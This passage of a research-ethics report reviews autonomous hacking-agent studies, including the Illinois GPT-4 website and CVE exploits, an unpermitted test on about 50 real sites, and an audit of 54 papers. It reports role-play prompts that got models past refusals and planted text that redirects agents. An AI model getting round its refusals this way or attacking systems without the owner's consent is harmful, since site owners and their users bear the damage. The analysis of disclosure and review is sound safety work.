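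Readers of the Linux news site LWN had the same argument in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (LWN, 2021). One of the letter's signatories wrote there that any harm from an experiment without consent counts, including wasted time. Another reader thought it absurd to put a bad patch in the same category as a secret drug trial, and mentioned an employer that sends its staff fake phishing emails. A third replied that someone senior approves such emails and employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. No one with authority over the kernel had approved the flawed patches.

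The IRB's ruling was also based on incomplete information. The IEEE S&P committee read the IRB documents in 2021 and concluded that the researchers had given too little detail about the experiment. The IRB might have decided differently with a full account, but by December 2020 the maintainers had already spent their time on the patches, and a different decision could not have undone that.

The IRB also did not say that the study was ethical. It had no reason to consider Linux users, who would have borne the risk if a flawed patch had been accepted. The IEEE S&P committee applied *The Menlo Report* to this wider group and found that the study had violated the autonomy of people who were affected without being its direct subjects, and had used a riskier method than necessary. But the chairs had relied on the IRB's finding when they kept the paper in the programme.

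The Linux kernel community has since set rules on consent in its *Researcher Guidelines*. Anyone may study public code and mailing lists, but an experiment on developers needs their explicit agreement. Developers consent in advance to patches sent in good faith, but not to intentionally flawed ones. Researchers who submit a patch must also explain how they found the problem, including any tools they used, and how they tested the fix. A team whose AI agent finds bugs and writes patches would therefore have to disclose the agent.

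### How conference ethics committees work

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, traced how the four leading security conferences came to review ethics. The four are the USENIX Security Symposium, IEEE S&P, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The study draws on 99 calls for papers and submission guidelines, 12 messages from program chairs, 37 review forms, and a search for ethics-related words in papers from 2000 to 2024. It also draws on interviews with ten junior researchers and ten senior ones, most of whom had chaired a program or ethics committee.

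Ethics-related words were largely absent from papers until the late 2000s. By 2024 they appeared in 22.3 per cent of papers, ranging from 16.5 per cent at CCS to 28.3 per cent at USENIX Security. Hantke and colleagues treat these figures only as background. The increase may come partly from growth in fields such as human-centred security, where authors have long discussed ethics, and a paper can mention ethics without meeting any standard.

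In the 2000s, a program committee could meet in one room and discuss every submission, and someone would usually raise ethical concerns before the vote. Conferences then grew too large for this, and submissions have more than doubled again since 2020. The Linux paper shows how a concern could get lost in the larger system. Nine of the 20 interviewees cited it as a reason for the stricter procedures, although one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security both set up ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. CCS leaves ethics review to track chairs, who each oversee papers in one research area.

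According to the committee chairs whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed, a case usually runs as follows:

1. A reviewer flags the paper on the review form as needing a closer look at its ethics.
2. One or two members of the ethics committee read it and assess how the authors handled the issue.
3. They put questions to the authors through the submission website, which keeps the authors anonymous.
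4. They make a recommendation to the program chairs, who decide whether to accept the paper. In rare cases the chairs accept it with a public statement about its ethics, as SIGCOMM did with Encore.

In May 2021, IEEE S&P announced plans for a committee that could itself reject papers, whatever their technical merit, and would also examine work with IRB approval. The chairs in the 2026 study described weaker committees that can only make recommendations. In practice the difference may be small, since program chairs have little reason to overrule a committee they asked for advice.

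The ethics committee sees only the papers that are flagged, and a reviewer who concentrates on the technical work may not notice an ethical problem. IEEE S&P therefore planned a checkbox for authors as well as one for reviewers. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees suggested that committees also read a random sample of unflagged papers to learn how much reviewers miss, which nobody currently knows.

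### Reviewing finished work

An IRB that reviews a plan before the study begins can change the experiment. It could have told the Minnesota team to use a simulated project or to get approval from someone senior in the kernel community. A conference committee sees the paper after the emails have gone out, so it can affect only what happens afterward.

Authors can still fix some problems at that stage. If they have told nobody about a flaw, they can report it while the paper is under review. In the first round of USENIX Security 2026, authors could answer their reviewers from 6 to 13 November 2025. If they reported a flaw that week, a 90-day disclosure window would end in February, six months before the conference. But if they had mistreated participants or broken into a company's server, they could not undo it. The committee can reject the paper, which may deter others, or publish it and risk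 rewarding the conduct.

Most interviewees would reject even very impressive results obtained unethically. One junior researcher disagreed, arguing that more people could work on a defence once the attack was public. Hantke and colleagues note that if a conference suppresses the results, another team may repeat the harmful experiment. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and one interviewee had seen one of the four conferences accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. A public statement on the first page avoids some of these problems, but copies that authors post online often lack it.

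Late review cannot replace approval beforehand, but it is a useful check on how well a team's limits on an offensive agent worked, since nobody can fully plan the agent's steps. A committee that reads the finished paper can ask for the logs and learn which machines the agent reached and what data it opened.

Three of the junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee while still designing a study. At least four senior researchers thought the committees had no time for this. Two recalled that such a service had once existed and had closed because hardly anyone used it, perhaps because the authors who most need advice do not realise they need it. Hantke and colleagues also describe a 2024 proposal by Dirksen and colleagues for federated review boards, which would examine studies early.

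The interviewees rated other reforms from 1 to 5. Adding outside ethics experts to the committees and providing guidance for particular research methods each averaged 4.60. USENIX Security had already paired philosophers with technical members in 2025, and two interviewees reported that it worked well. A single committee for all four conferences scored 4.00, though even its supporters doubted that the organisers could agree on money and responsibility. A badge for papers with exemplary ethics came last at 2.45. The sample was small, and people interested in ethics were more likely to volunteer, so the scores indicate which ideas appeal to people who care about the subject. They are a poor guide to cost because the interviewers had told participants to ignore feasibility.

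### The rules in 2026

USENIX Security has the most detailed requirements. In its 2026 call for papers, USENIX requires every submission to include an "Ethical Considerations" appendix of up to one page. Authors must also attest that they have read the ethics guidelines, that they believe the research was ethical, and that their plans after publication are ethical. The chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

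The appendix must contain a stakeholder analysis or justify another approach. A stakeholder is anyone the research or its publication could affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) links this requirement to a concern that authors may not realise what their work could do to other people. Hantke and colleagues summarise the USENIX guidelines under four topics: stakeholders, the impacts on them, mitigations, and the decision to proceed.

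The team that attacked the furniture retailer's site would have to list the retailer, its customers, the other shops that run the same program, the program's maker and the developer of the AI model. The main impact on the customers is that strangers could read their orders, which the team could have prevented by testing a copy of the site with invented data. The danger to the other shops begins with publication, so the mitigation is to report the flaw and wait for a fix before publishing. The team would then have to defend running the agent at all and publishing what it found.

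A separate USENIX rule requires authors to share their code and data with reviewers at submission or explain in an "Open Science" appendix why they cannot. One acceptable reason is to stop criminals from using an attack before defences are in place. This exception is especially relevant to offensive agents, because the code that lets a reviewer check the results could also let someone else attack a shop. Authors therefore have to weigh whether to release the code in their ethics appendix and explain the decision in the Open Science appendix.

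ACM CCS has adopted much of this. Its 2026 paper template refers authors to the USENIX Security policy and places the ethics section outside the page limit. CCS describes ethics board approval as neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. This wording suits an international conference and avoids the mistake IEEE S&P made in 2020. Financial Cryptography and Data Security, a smaller conference, took its rules from IEEE S&P, so changes at the leading venues can spread.

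| Conference | Written ethics statement | Guidance for authors | Who examines ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | One-page appendix in every paper | Stakeholder analysis, or a justified alternative | Ethics committee |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Section after the 12 pages of main text | USENIX Security's 2026 policy | Track chairs |
| IEEE S&P | Not compulsory for every paper as of 2025 | *The Menlo Report*, in its calls since 2022 | Ethics committee |
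| NDSS | Not compulsory for every paper as of 2025 | *The Menlo Report*, in its 2025 call | Ethics committee |
| Financial Cryptography 2026 | Clear evidence that the work meets ethical standards | Rules adapted from IEEE S&P, including some on disclosing flaws | Program chairs, who consult the authors |

In *Ethics and Etiquette*, the organisers of Financial Cryptography and Data Security reserve the right to reject a paper over serious ethical concerns, as do those of the larger conferences. Conferences differ in what they require authors to write about ethics before anyone has raised a concern. These requirements also change often. Half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees complained that even a single conference rewrites its guidelines from year to year, so authors who resubmit a rejected paper may have to rewrite its ethics section.

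### The dispute over mandatory statements

USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, the first of the four leading conferences to do so. The main argument for the rule is that voluntary statements miss the papers that most need them. Hantke and colleagues report the view that the papers with the most ethical problems come from researchers who don't realise that ethics applies to their work. A technical reviewer may not raise the issue either, whereas a compulsory section makes these researchers consider it at least once. More than half of the interviewees said that writing one helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. The sections also give newcomers examples to learn from, much as Partridge and Allman had hoped in 2015.

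The objection to requiring an ethics section is that authors learn to write acceptable text without changing what they do. USENIX Security turned away more than 20 per cent of submissions in the first round under the new rule, mainly for missing ethics sections. Because this test looked for a correctly titled page, it could reject a careful team and pass a careless one. Two junior researchers admitted copying wording from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior colleague compared the rule to complicated password requirements, which lead people to reuse passwords or choose weaker ones.

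Some researchers also doubt that every paper needs an ethics statement. Six interviewees gave examples where there may be nothing to discuss, such as cryptographic theory and analysing code on one's own computer. Two others thought serious problems had been too rare to justify the burden on everyone. USENIX responds that it runs an applied security conference and expects ethics to play some role in every submission. The burden is also fairly light, because a simple study needs only a few sentences and the statement does not count towards the page limit.

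The Linux case partly supports both sides. A compulsory ethics section would have put the question of consent in front of all four reviewers, making one person's brief comment harder to overlook. But reviewers would have relied on the authors' account, and these authors had given their IRB too little detail and described their patches misleadingly in the paper. An ethics statement works best when authors are unaware of an ethical problem, and protects much less when they leave out important facts, whether or not they mean to.

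Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the requirement but defining exceptions. Authors would first answer a short checklist about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed. Those with nothing to report could certify this and skip the full discussion. Several interviewees wanted a similar checklist with room for free text.

A checklist would be more useful still if teams had to give facts that a reviewer can verify. A team can easily write that it took care to minimise harm, but this is nearly impossible to check. For the furniture shop, a reviewer could ask for the retailer's written permission, the date on which the team reported the flaw to the program's maker, and the date on which it reported the safeguard bypass to the model's developer. Happe and Cito look for disclosures of this kind in their audit of papers on hacking agents. A team could still lie about them,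 but it could not satisfy the reviewer with a paragraph copied from another paper.

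## The 2024 papers on agents that hack websites and exploit known flaws

In 2024, a year before USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory, a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign posted three papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang worked on all three, and Qiusi Zhan on two. The team reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could carry out attacks without human help. They withheld the instructions they had given the model, and other researchers disagreed about whether this protected anyone.

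### Three agents built on GPT-4

In the first paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a web browser, a command line and a tool for running Python code, and gave it six public documents on web hacking. In the prompt, the written instructions the model receives at the start, they told it to be creative, pursue promising strategies to the end and try something else after a failure.

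The team built 15 websites in an isolated environment, each with a flaw, and set the agent a goal such as stealing private user information, without telling it which flaw to look for. The agent had five ten-minute attempts per site, and one success was enough because a real attacker needs to get in only once. The agent broke into 11 of the 15 sites. The older GPT-3.5 broke into one, and eight open-source models broke into none.

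In a closing statement on impact and disclosure, Fang and colleagues accept that criminals could use their results, but argue that academics should investigate what agents can do. They withheld the full prompt, the names of the six documents and detailed steps for reproducing the work, but offered to share specifics with researchers on request. They also told OpenAI about their findings before publication. OpenAI's service had not blocked the attacks, so the team had no safeguard bypass to report.

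In April 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues) extended the work from invented websites to flaws in real software. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is already public but that some users have not yet patched. The team reproduced 15 of them on isolated systems, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. When the agent could read the public description of a flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15, or 87 per cent. Without the descriptions it exploited only one, although it correctly identified a third of the flaws. This matters for coordinated disclosure because the agent's success depended largely on the same public descriptions that administrators use to decide what to patch.

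The April paper also has an ethics statement. The team again notified OpenAI before publication, and this time OpenAI asked it not to release the prompts. The statement does not give OpenAI's reasons. Fang and colleagues agreed to share the prompts only on request and cited the paper on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a precedent for leaving out details for ethical reasons.

The third paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, June 2024), tested several agents working together. One agent explored a website and planned the attack. A second then chose among six others, most of which specialised in one type of flaw or tool. A zero-day vulnerability is usually a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. The flaws in this study were public, but the agents did not know about them because they had appeared after GPT-4's training data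 ended. The team of agents exploited 53 per cent of the 15 flaws tested.

The version of this paper posted in June 2024 had no ethics statement. It left out code and prompts without explaining why, and it did not mention any contact with OpenAI. Happe and Cito's 2026 audit lists the paper as having an ethics section and conditional access, so a later version may have added them.

In one of the June trials, an agent attacking a program for managing websites exploited a flaw other than the one in the public CVE entry. Somebody may have already reported this flaw, or it may be behaviour that the developers accept. The paper does not discuss these possibilities or whether the team told the developers. Even a test that uses only known flaws can therefore uncover something that the researchers need to report.

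| Paper | Task | Success in at least one of five attempts | Success per attempt | Estimated cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Find and exploit a flaw on a test website | 73% | 43% | $9.81 |
| April 2024 | Exploit a published flaw with its description | 87% | 40% | $8.80 |
| June 2024 | Find and exploit a published flaw without its description | 53% | 33% | $24.39 |

### The test on about 50 real websites

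In the February paper, Fang and colleagues also tested their best agent on about 50 real websites that they considered likely to have flaws. They excluded static pages and sites built from secure templates, and favoured older sites, which they thought nobody was maintaining. The agent found one flaw, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. Because the site did not record personal information, they concluded that the flaw had caused no concrete harm. They looked for the creator's contact details but found none, so they decided to withhold the site's identity until they could report the flaw.

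Withholding the site's name was consistent with coordinated disclosure, but it did not get the flaw fixed. A CERT or the site's hosting company might have passed on a message, but the paper mentions neither. The way the team chose its targets also made this outcome likely, because messages to the owners of unmaintained sites often go unanswered.

Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, ask how the team got approval for the testing. They assume the team worked within a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws and usually pays for what they find. The February paper mentions no such programme or other permission. An owner who invites testing normally provides a way to report the results, so the missing contact details suggest that this owner had not invited testing. Some of the other owners may have agreed, but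 it is hard to see how the team could have obtained consent from the owners of sites it had picked because they looked abandoned.

The test may well have done no damage, since public websites already receive a lot of hostile traffic and one more visitor trying common attacks would rarely make a difference. But the agent had a browser and a command line, and the account of the test describes no limits on what it could change. The selection criteria also did not exclude sites that held personal data. If the agent had found a way into a customer database, the team would have had strangers' records, and an ethics board would have had a much harder question to decide.

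The impact statement leaves all this out. It says the team tested its agents on sandboxed websites, meaning isolated copies, to avoid affecting real systems or breaking laws. The 15 test sites were sandboxed, but the other 50 were not. A news item from the university's Siebel School, *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, also describes the tests as confined to sandboxed sites. A reviewer who read only the impact statement would have had no reason to ask about permission.

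### The dispute over releasing code and prompts

Fang and colleagues defended their secrecy by writing that researchers in traditional cybersecurity commonly describe a method without releasing the code or detailed instructions, so that others have time to put protections in place.

Happe and Cito (2025) dispute this account of the custom by distinguishing between kinds of attack software. Researchers often hold back an exploit for one particular flaw until the vendor has had time to fix it. Tools that automate a general technique, such as sqlmap, which tests for a common type of database flaw, are usually open source from the start. Some companies that sell software for secretly controlling machines after a break-in check their buyers' backgrounds, though free alternatives exist. Happe and Cito group agents with the general tools. They recommend that researchers report any flaws an agent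 finds but feel free to release the agent. They think an agent's greater independence calls for precautions such as human approval of dangerous steps, rather than secrecy. They have a stake in the answer because they build and publish such agents themselves.

Withholding the prompts differs from keeping an unpatched flaw secret. Someone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret is waiting for a patch or a deadline. OpenAI could watch for misuse or train a later model to refuse, but it could not patch every website that GPT-4 might attack. The Illinois team also set no date for releasing its prompts.

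The security specialist Chris Rohlf raised a more practical objection within weeks of the first paper. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he pointed out that the attacks were not new and that ordinary tools such as sqlmap and Burp had automated similar ones for years. Without the prompts or any details of the test sites, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4 had done anything difficult. Rohlf thought releasing these details was unlikely to put anyone at risk. He was also unimpressed that GPT-4 had found only one flaw in 50 sites, which the team had chosen because they were likely to be vulnerable.

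Fang and colleagues answered part of this criticism in their April paper, where they compared their agent with two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit. Neither tool exploited any of the flaws. However, the researchers could not run these tools on several of the flaws, and they did not test the two tools that Rohlf had named.

Secrecy also made errors harder to resolve. The June paper reports a success rate of 33.3 per cent per attempt but uses 18 per cent to calculate the cost of a successful attack. At the higher rate, a success would have cost about $13 instead of $24. Readers cannot check which figure is right because the paper does not include the team's logs. In *LLMs as Hackers* (2023, later revised), Happe, Kaplan and Cito compared which agents other researchers could reproduce, and noted that the Illinois team had not disclosed its background documents. When Fang and colleagues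 removed those documents in June, the success rate per attempt fell to a quarter.

In April, the Illinois team found that an agent tested by Phuong and colleagues had performed much worse than its own. The team could only guess that the prompt explained the difference, because the details of that agent were not public either.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, made the opposite choice in August. Their benchmark contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which contestants exploit deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text. They tested eight models. Without hints, none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues published the tasks, the data and the agent. Their ethics statement names the Illinois papers as examples of withholding and gives several reasons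 for not following them:

- Open-source testing tools such as Metasploit also help criminals, but security professionals accept them because the benefits are much larger.
- Other teams had already released similar agents, so one more would add little risk.
- Governments that want to regulate AI need evidence about what agents can do.
- Other researchers need the code to check the results and build on them.

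The last reason is especially strong for a benchmark, which is of little use if nobody else can run it. The argument from earlier releases is weaker. Each release makes the next one look harmless, so a series of small steps can add up to a large risk that nobody has assessed as a whole. Zhang and colleagues also justified their release by saying that 2024 agents were weak, but they warned that later agents might do far more harm than existing tools and that the release could make this happen sooner.

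### How agents differ from older tools

By July 2026 agents had become much stronger, and Happe and Cito had become more cautious. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that agents lack three limits that made older tools manageable:

- **Predictable actions.** An ordinary scanner gives much the same result each time. A model may choose different steps on each run, and its explanation afterwards may be invented. The user can also swap in a stronger model, which changes what the tool can do without its author having any say.
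- **Bounded impact.** The author of an exploit for one flaw can warn the vendor and wait for a patch. Building an agent is more like teaching students how to test systems, so its author has no single vendor to warn. Text planted on a hostile website may even redirect the agent against someone else.
- **A limited set of users.** Older tools took skill, and people tended to absorb professional ethics while they acquired it. An agent lets people attack systems without that training.

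Happe and colleagues acknowledge that older tools sometimes lacked one of these limits. A fuzzer feeds a program unusual input until something breaks. Its findings are unpredictable, but it produces only a list of faults, and it requires the kind of infrastructure that defenders have, which limits who can use it. Metasploit made ready-made exploits available to more people, but its collection is fixed and a person picks the target. The remaining limits contained the risk in those cases, whereas with agents all three fail at once.

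This is a good reason to doubt the earlier comparison with sqlmap, but it supports controls on models more strongly than controls on researchers' code, because most of the unpredictability and skill come from the model. The Illinois team's April agent was only 91 lines of code. Happe and colleagues accordingly recommend that developers keep models with strong offensive abilities on their own servers and verify who uses them, much as some sellers of attack software check their buyers. They also advise researchers to put attack components behind access controls when their work helps both attackers and defenders. But they see value in openness, since cheap agents could let organisations that cannot afford experts test their security.

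### Whether withholding still protects anyone

Withholding the documents and the detailed prompt probably gave some protection in February 2024. When Fang and colleagues removed both, the share of test sites their agent could break into fell from 73 to 13 per cent, so someone who copied only the published outline would have started with a much weaker agent. But a capable programmer could have rebuilt the full agent with some trial and error. The documents came from the public web, the paper explains what the prompt encouraged the model to do, and the whole agent took as few as 85 lines of code.

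The choice of model mattered at least as much, and attackers can now choose far better ones. Happe and colleagues report that Cochise, an open-source agent by Happe and Cito, became 16 to 25 times more successful with models released from about November 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has comparable abilities, the same month. Recent research suggests that small models, which people can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring their use, can be competitive at some of these tasks.

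An attacker with one of these models has little use for a prompt that the Illinois team wrote to keep GPT-4 from getting stuck. Keeping the 2024 prompts secret now protects almost nobody, but it still prevents other researchers from checking the results. A fixed release date, perhaps a year after publication, would have preserved most of the early protection and ended the secrecy once it stopped being useful.

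Releasing an agent can still do harm. Better models also strengthen agents that are already public, and an author cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A claim that a prototype is too weak for real attacks may be true at publication but false a year later. Happe and colleagues report that attackers used an open-source agent program to break into Thailand's finance ministry. This shows that criminals do use such software, though they might have broken in without it.

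Withholding specific facts works better than withholding general methods. The identity of the unrepaired website is still worth protecting, because publishing it would tell attackers where to look. This protection weakens as agents improve, since another agent could find the same flaw without help.

### Review boards for misuse risk

If both release and secrecy can be wrong, someone has to judge individual cases. The life sciences have a procedure for dual-use research of concern, which is work that others could misuse, for example to make biological weapons. Happe and colleagues suggest adapting this procedure to offensive agents. Before publication, special review boards would assess how far a new system could spread the ability to attack. The most dangerous systems would need precautions comparable to the safety levels of biological laboratories. For instance, if a model could sabotage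 critical infrastructure on its own, researchers would test it only in isolation and would not publish it openly.

They also want conferences and journals to require a structured dual-use assessment of whether the work helps defenders or attackers more, what safeguards it has, whether a release can be undone, and how easily others could deploy the system.

Unlike an IRB, such a board would consider what other people might do with the results. It could have told the Illinois team which parts to withhold and for how long. It could also have decided who qualified for the prompts "on request", instead of leaving that choice to the researchers. But a review just before publication would have come too late for the owners of the 50 websites, which the team had already tested.

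The comparison with biology also has a weakness, which Happe and colleagues acknowledge. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits who can misuse a published method. An agent costs little to run and almost nothing to copy. If a board stops one paper, a team in a country without such boards may publish a similar agent a month later. A board would also have to review more than scientific breakthroughs, because even a small drop in the cost of attacks can overwhelm defenders. It might have to read a large share of the field's papers, and the proposal does not specify who would do this or what standard they would apply.

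Better models would also make the board's decisions out of date. An agent that a board approved after seeing it fail with GPT-4 could be much more capable when the same code runs on a 2026 model. In their 2026 audit, Happe and Cito propose that ethics statements discuss how future models could change the assessment. A board could go further and have authors test their code with the strongest model available, so that its decision is at least based on a current result.

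## An audit of 54 papers on autonomous hacking agents

The Illinois papers show one team's choices. To see how common those choices were, Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on offensive agents for what the authors wrote about ethics, risk and disclosure. The main finding of the 2026 version, *Recognition Without Mitigation*, is that many authors acknowledge that criminals could misuse their agent, but few describe a step to prevent it. The figures for ethics review and disclosure are much smaller and are easy to misread, because most of the 54 papers had nothing to review or disclose.

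### Choosing and scoring the papers

A paper qualified if it presented a prototype that fits Happe and Cito's definition of an offensive agent. Nine of the 54 agents require a person to approve their commands, and the other 45 do not.

Happe and Cito found 35 papers by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications. They then looked for later work that cited either of two early papers but was missing from Scopus. This added 19 papers, all posted online as preprints.

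The 35 include both seed papers. *Getting pwn'd by AI* (Happe and Cito, 2023) connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine, ran the commands it suggested and fed the output back until the model gained administrator rights. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early tool for using language models in security tests, which keeps a person involved to correct errors.

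This kind of citation search finds only papers that cite a seed paper, and the final list has notable gaps. It includes two of the three Illinois papers but not the one from February 2024, so the counts omit its test on about 50 real websites. Cybench is also absent. Happe and Cito did not exclude their own work, and five of the 54 papers list one or both of them as authors.

They scored each paper on eleven dimensions:

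- whether it has a titled ethics section;
- what benefits it expects from the research;
- what harm it says the research could do;
- whether it recognises dual use, meaning that attackers as well as defenders could use the agent;
- whether it considers how future models could change the risk;
- how the researchers protected their test environment;
- whether an ethics board reviewed the study;
- whether the researchers disclosed any new flaws they found;
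- whether they reported any safeguard bypass to the model's developer;
- how they released their code and prompts;
- what concrete measures they took against misuse.

For most dimensions, the possible scores were explicit, partial, absent and not applicable. For example, a team that found no new flaw got "not applicable" for disclosing flaws. One person did most of the coding, with language models as a check. The sample is more than five times the size of Pauley and McDaniel's.

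### The gap between recognising misuse and preventing it

| What the paper reports | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the test environment | 49 | 91% |
| Recognition of dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Code released openly | 21 | 39% |
| A titled ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |

At least 23 papers recognise dual use and describe no countermeasure. The size of this gap depends on how strictly one reads the papers. An earlier 2026 draft of the audit, which reported only explicit statements, listed 21 papers (39 per cent) as recognising dual use and 4 (7 per cent) as describing countermeasures. In both versions, papers recognise dual use roughly four or five times as often as they report countermeasures, so the gap does not seem to depend on a few borderline scores.

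Happe and Cito's examples of countermeasures include releasing an agent only to people the team has checked, withholding the prompts, and telling the model's developer and delaying publication. They cite the Illinois team's April 2024 paper as an example of withholding prompts. A good score therefore shows only that a team tried a countermeasure, whether or not it worked.

Happe and Cito do not count a protected test environment as a countermeasure. They argue that a sandbox protects the experiment, while the danger to the public begins when others can run the agent. They are right about released agents, but they undervalue isolation during the research. In *AutoAttacker* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), an agent attacked Windows and Linux machines on a virtual network with no internet access. The researchers isolated the network so that the attacks could not get out, which protected outsiders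 as well as themselves. If the Illinois team had kept to its own isolated test sites, the owners of the 50 real sites would have needed no further protection from the experiment. The figure of 91 per cent is therefore good news about how researchers run their tests, although isolation does not make what they publish afterwards any safer.

Human approval has a similar limit. Happe and colleagues describe it as protection against accidents by honest users, because a criminal running the same agent can approve every attack. Papers whose agents ask for approval seem to discuss misuse a little more often. In the earlier draft, 5 of those 9 papers explicitly recognised dual use, compared with 16 of the 45 others. With only nine papers in one group, this difference could easily be chance.

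The figure for countermeasures is low, but some papers may not need any. A weak agent that strings together public tools may add almost nothing to what attackers already have, so releasing it without restrictions might be reasonable. Happe and Cito themselves argued in 2025 that researchers should feel free to release general-purpose agents. But a team that has reached this conclusion can say so in a sentence or two and name the harm it is prepared to accept. In the earlier draft's count, only four papers stated which harms remained.

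### Counting only the papers that had something to report

The audit's figures for review and disclosure look alarming. One paper in 54 disclosed a new flaw, which is 2 per cent. None had formal approval from an IRB, and none reported a safeguard bypass to the model's developer. Yet a team can disclose a flaw only if it has found one, so the share of all 54 papers mixes neglect with cases where there was nothing to do. The applicable cases give a different picture:

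| Safeguard | Papers that report it | Share of all 54 | Applicable papers | Exact 95% interval for the applicable papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a new flaw | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| Report of a bypass to the developer | 0 | 0% | 9 | 0% to 34% |
| Formal IRB review | 0 | 0% | 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Any ethics screening | 1 | 2% | 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The last column gives the range of true rates compatible with each count. For the bypasses, suppose that a proportion *p* of all teams in this position would report one. The chance that none of nine independent teams reports is (1 − *p*)⁹, which falls to 2.5 per cent when *p* is about 0.34, the upper end of the interval. If one team in five normally reported its bypasses, a run of nine papers with no report would still occur about 13 per cent of the time. The count is good evidence that reporting is not routine, but not that it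 never happens.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the papers were independent draws from a larger field, but offensive-agent researchers read and copy one another. If later teams adopted the practices of the two seed papers, nine papers provide less information than nine unrelated ones would.

### One paper with new flaws

The only paper that scored for disclosing a flaw is by Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*. They used an agent, with human oversight, to examine a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, and they report 38 vulnerabilities. They tried to contact all three manufacturers before publication. The exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports or research from outsiders.

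The researchers say they are withholding specific exploitation details until patches exist, but the paper still describes several of the weaknesses closely. They also chose not to apply for CVE identifiers because they think the CVE system mainly gives researchers credit and does little to get such products repaired. But without identifiers, owners of these robots will have a harder time finding out whether an update fixed a particular flaw.

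The audit counts this as disclosure, which is fair because the researchers cannot force a company to read a report. But "1 of 1" means only that they tried to warn three manufacturers, one of which refused to take part. It doesn't show that anyone repaired the robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also reached the manufacturers' live systems, where they could see customers' email addresses. The main text mentions neither permission from the manufacturers nor ethics review, so the audit, which records review separately from disclosure, also lists the paper among the nine that lack a review.

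The denominator of one may also be too low. The Illinois team's June 2024 paper leaves open whether the unexpected flaw its agent exploited was new, and the audit treats disclosure as not applicable there. The audit also misses any flaw that a team found, told nobody about and left out of its paper. Papers that mention a new flaw are likely to come from researchers who are proud of how they handled it, which raises the apparent disclosure rate.

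### One ethics screening and nine missing reviews

Only *AutoAttacker* reports an ethics screening. Before starting work, Xu and colleagues presented their goals and study design to their institution's Responsible AI board, which included representatives of its IRB, ethics and security groups. The study did not need formal IRB approval because it had no human participants. The ethics representatives allowed the work, partly because the organisation needed to know what language models could do against networks like its own. Security staff then approved the plan to keep the attacks inside the virtual network.

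For this kind of research, that was arguably better than ordinary IRB approval, because the review took place before the experiment and included people who could judge whether an agent might escape. The study would count as having no approval in an audit limited to IRBs, and might count as having IRB review if any mention of a board were enough. Happe and Cito avoid both mistakes by scoring partial answers separately.

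The screening seems to have missed a role-play passage in the agent's instructions that was intended to overcome refusals. In a test of ten questions about attacks, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models answered none without the passage, and GPT-4 answered one. With it, all four models answered all ten. *AutoAttacker* does not mention reporting this to the models' developers, so the only paper with an ethics screening is also one of the nine with an unreported bypass.

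Nine other papers lack a review that may have been needed under the audit's rules. Many of these scores depend on a debatable rule. Happe and Cito treat any agent that operates over the public internet as possibly needing review, whatever it reaches there. This is sensible in one respect, because an agent with internet access can stray to a machine that the researchers never chose. But in four of the nine papers, the agents reached only test systems. *PentestGPT*, for instance, attacked machines on HackTheBox, a training platform whose owner invites people to break into them, so a review board would probably have found no people to protect.

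If those four papers do not count, five missing reviews remain, and the need for review is clearer in some than in others. *Cybersecurity AI* has a strong case for review because the researchers handled data about a manufacturer's customers. *Getting pwn'd by AI* is less clear. Happe and Cito had a company's approval to plan a test against it. The agent read the company's website and listed employees and email addresses as possible phishing targets, but it declined to send messages or scan the network. The company's approval did not include its employees' consent. Still, the addresses were on a public page, and a board might have decided that they were not private information in the legal sense.

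Happe and Cito scored this paper, which they wrote, as lacking an ethics review. They also counted it among the nine with an unreported bypass, because they had found wordings that made GPT-3.5 refuse less often. They had an interest in the audit's result, having helped to found the field, but these scores suggest that they did not favor their own work. Both work in Vienna, and European universities often have no formal review, so there may have been no board to ask.

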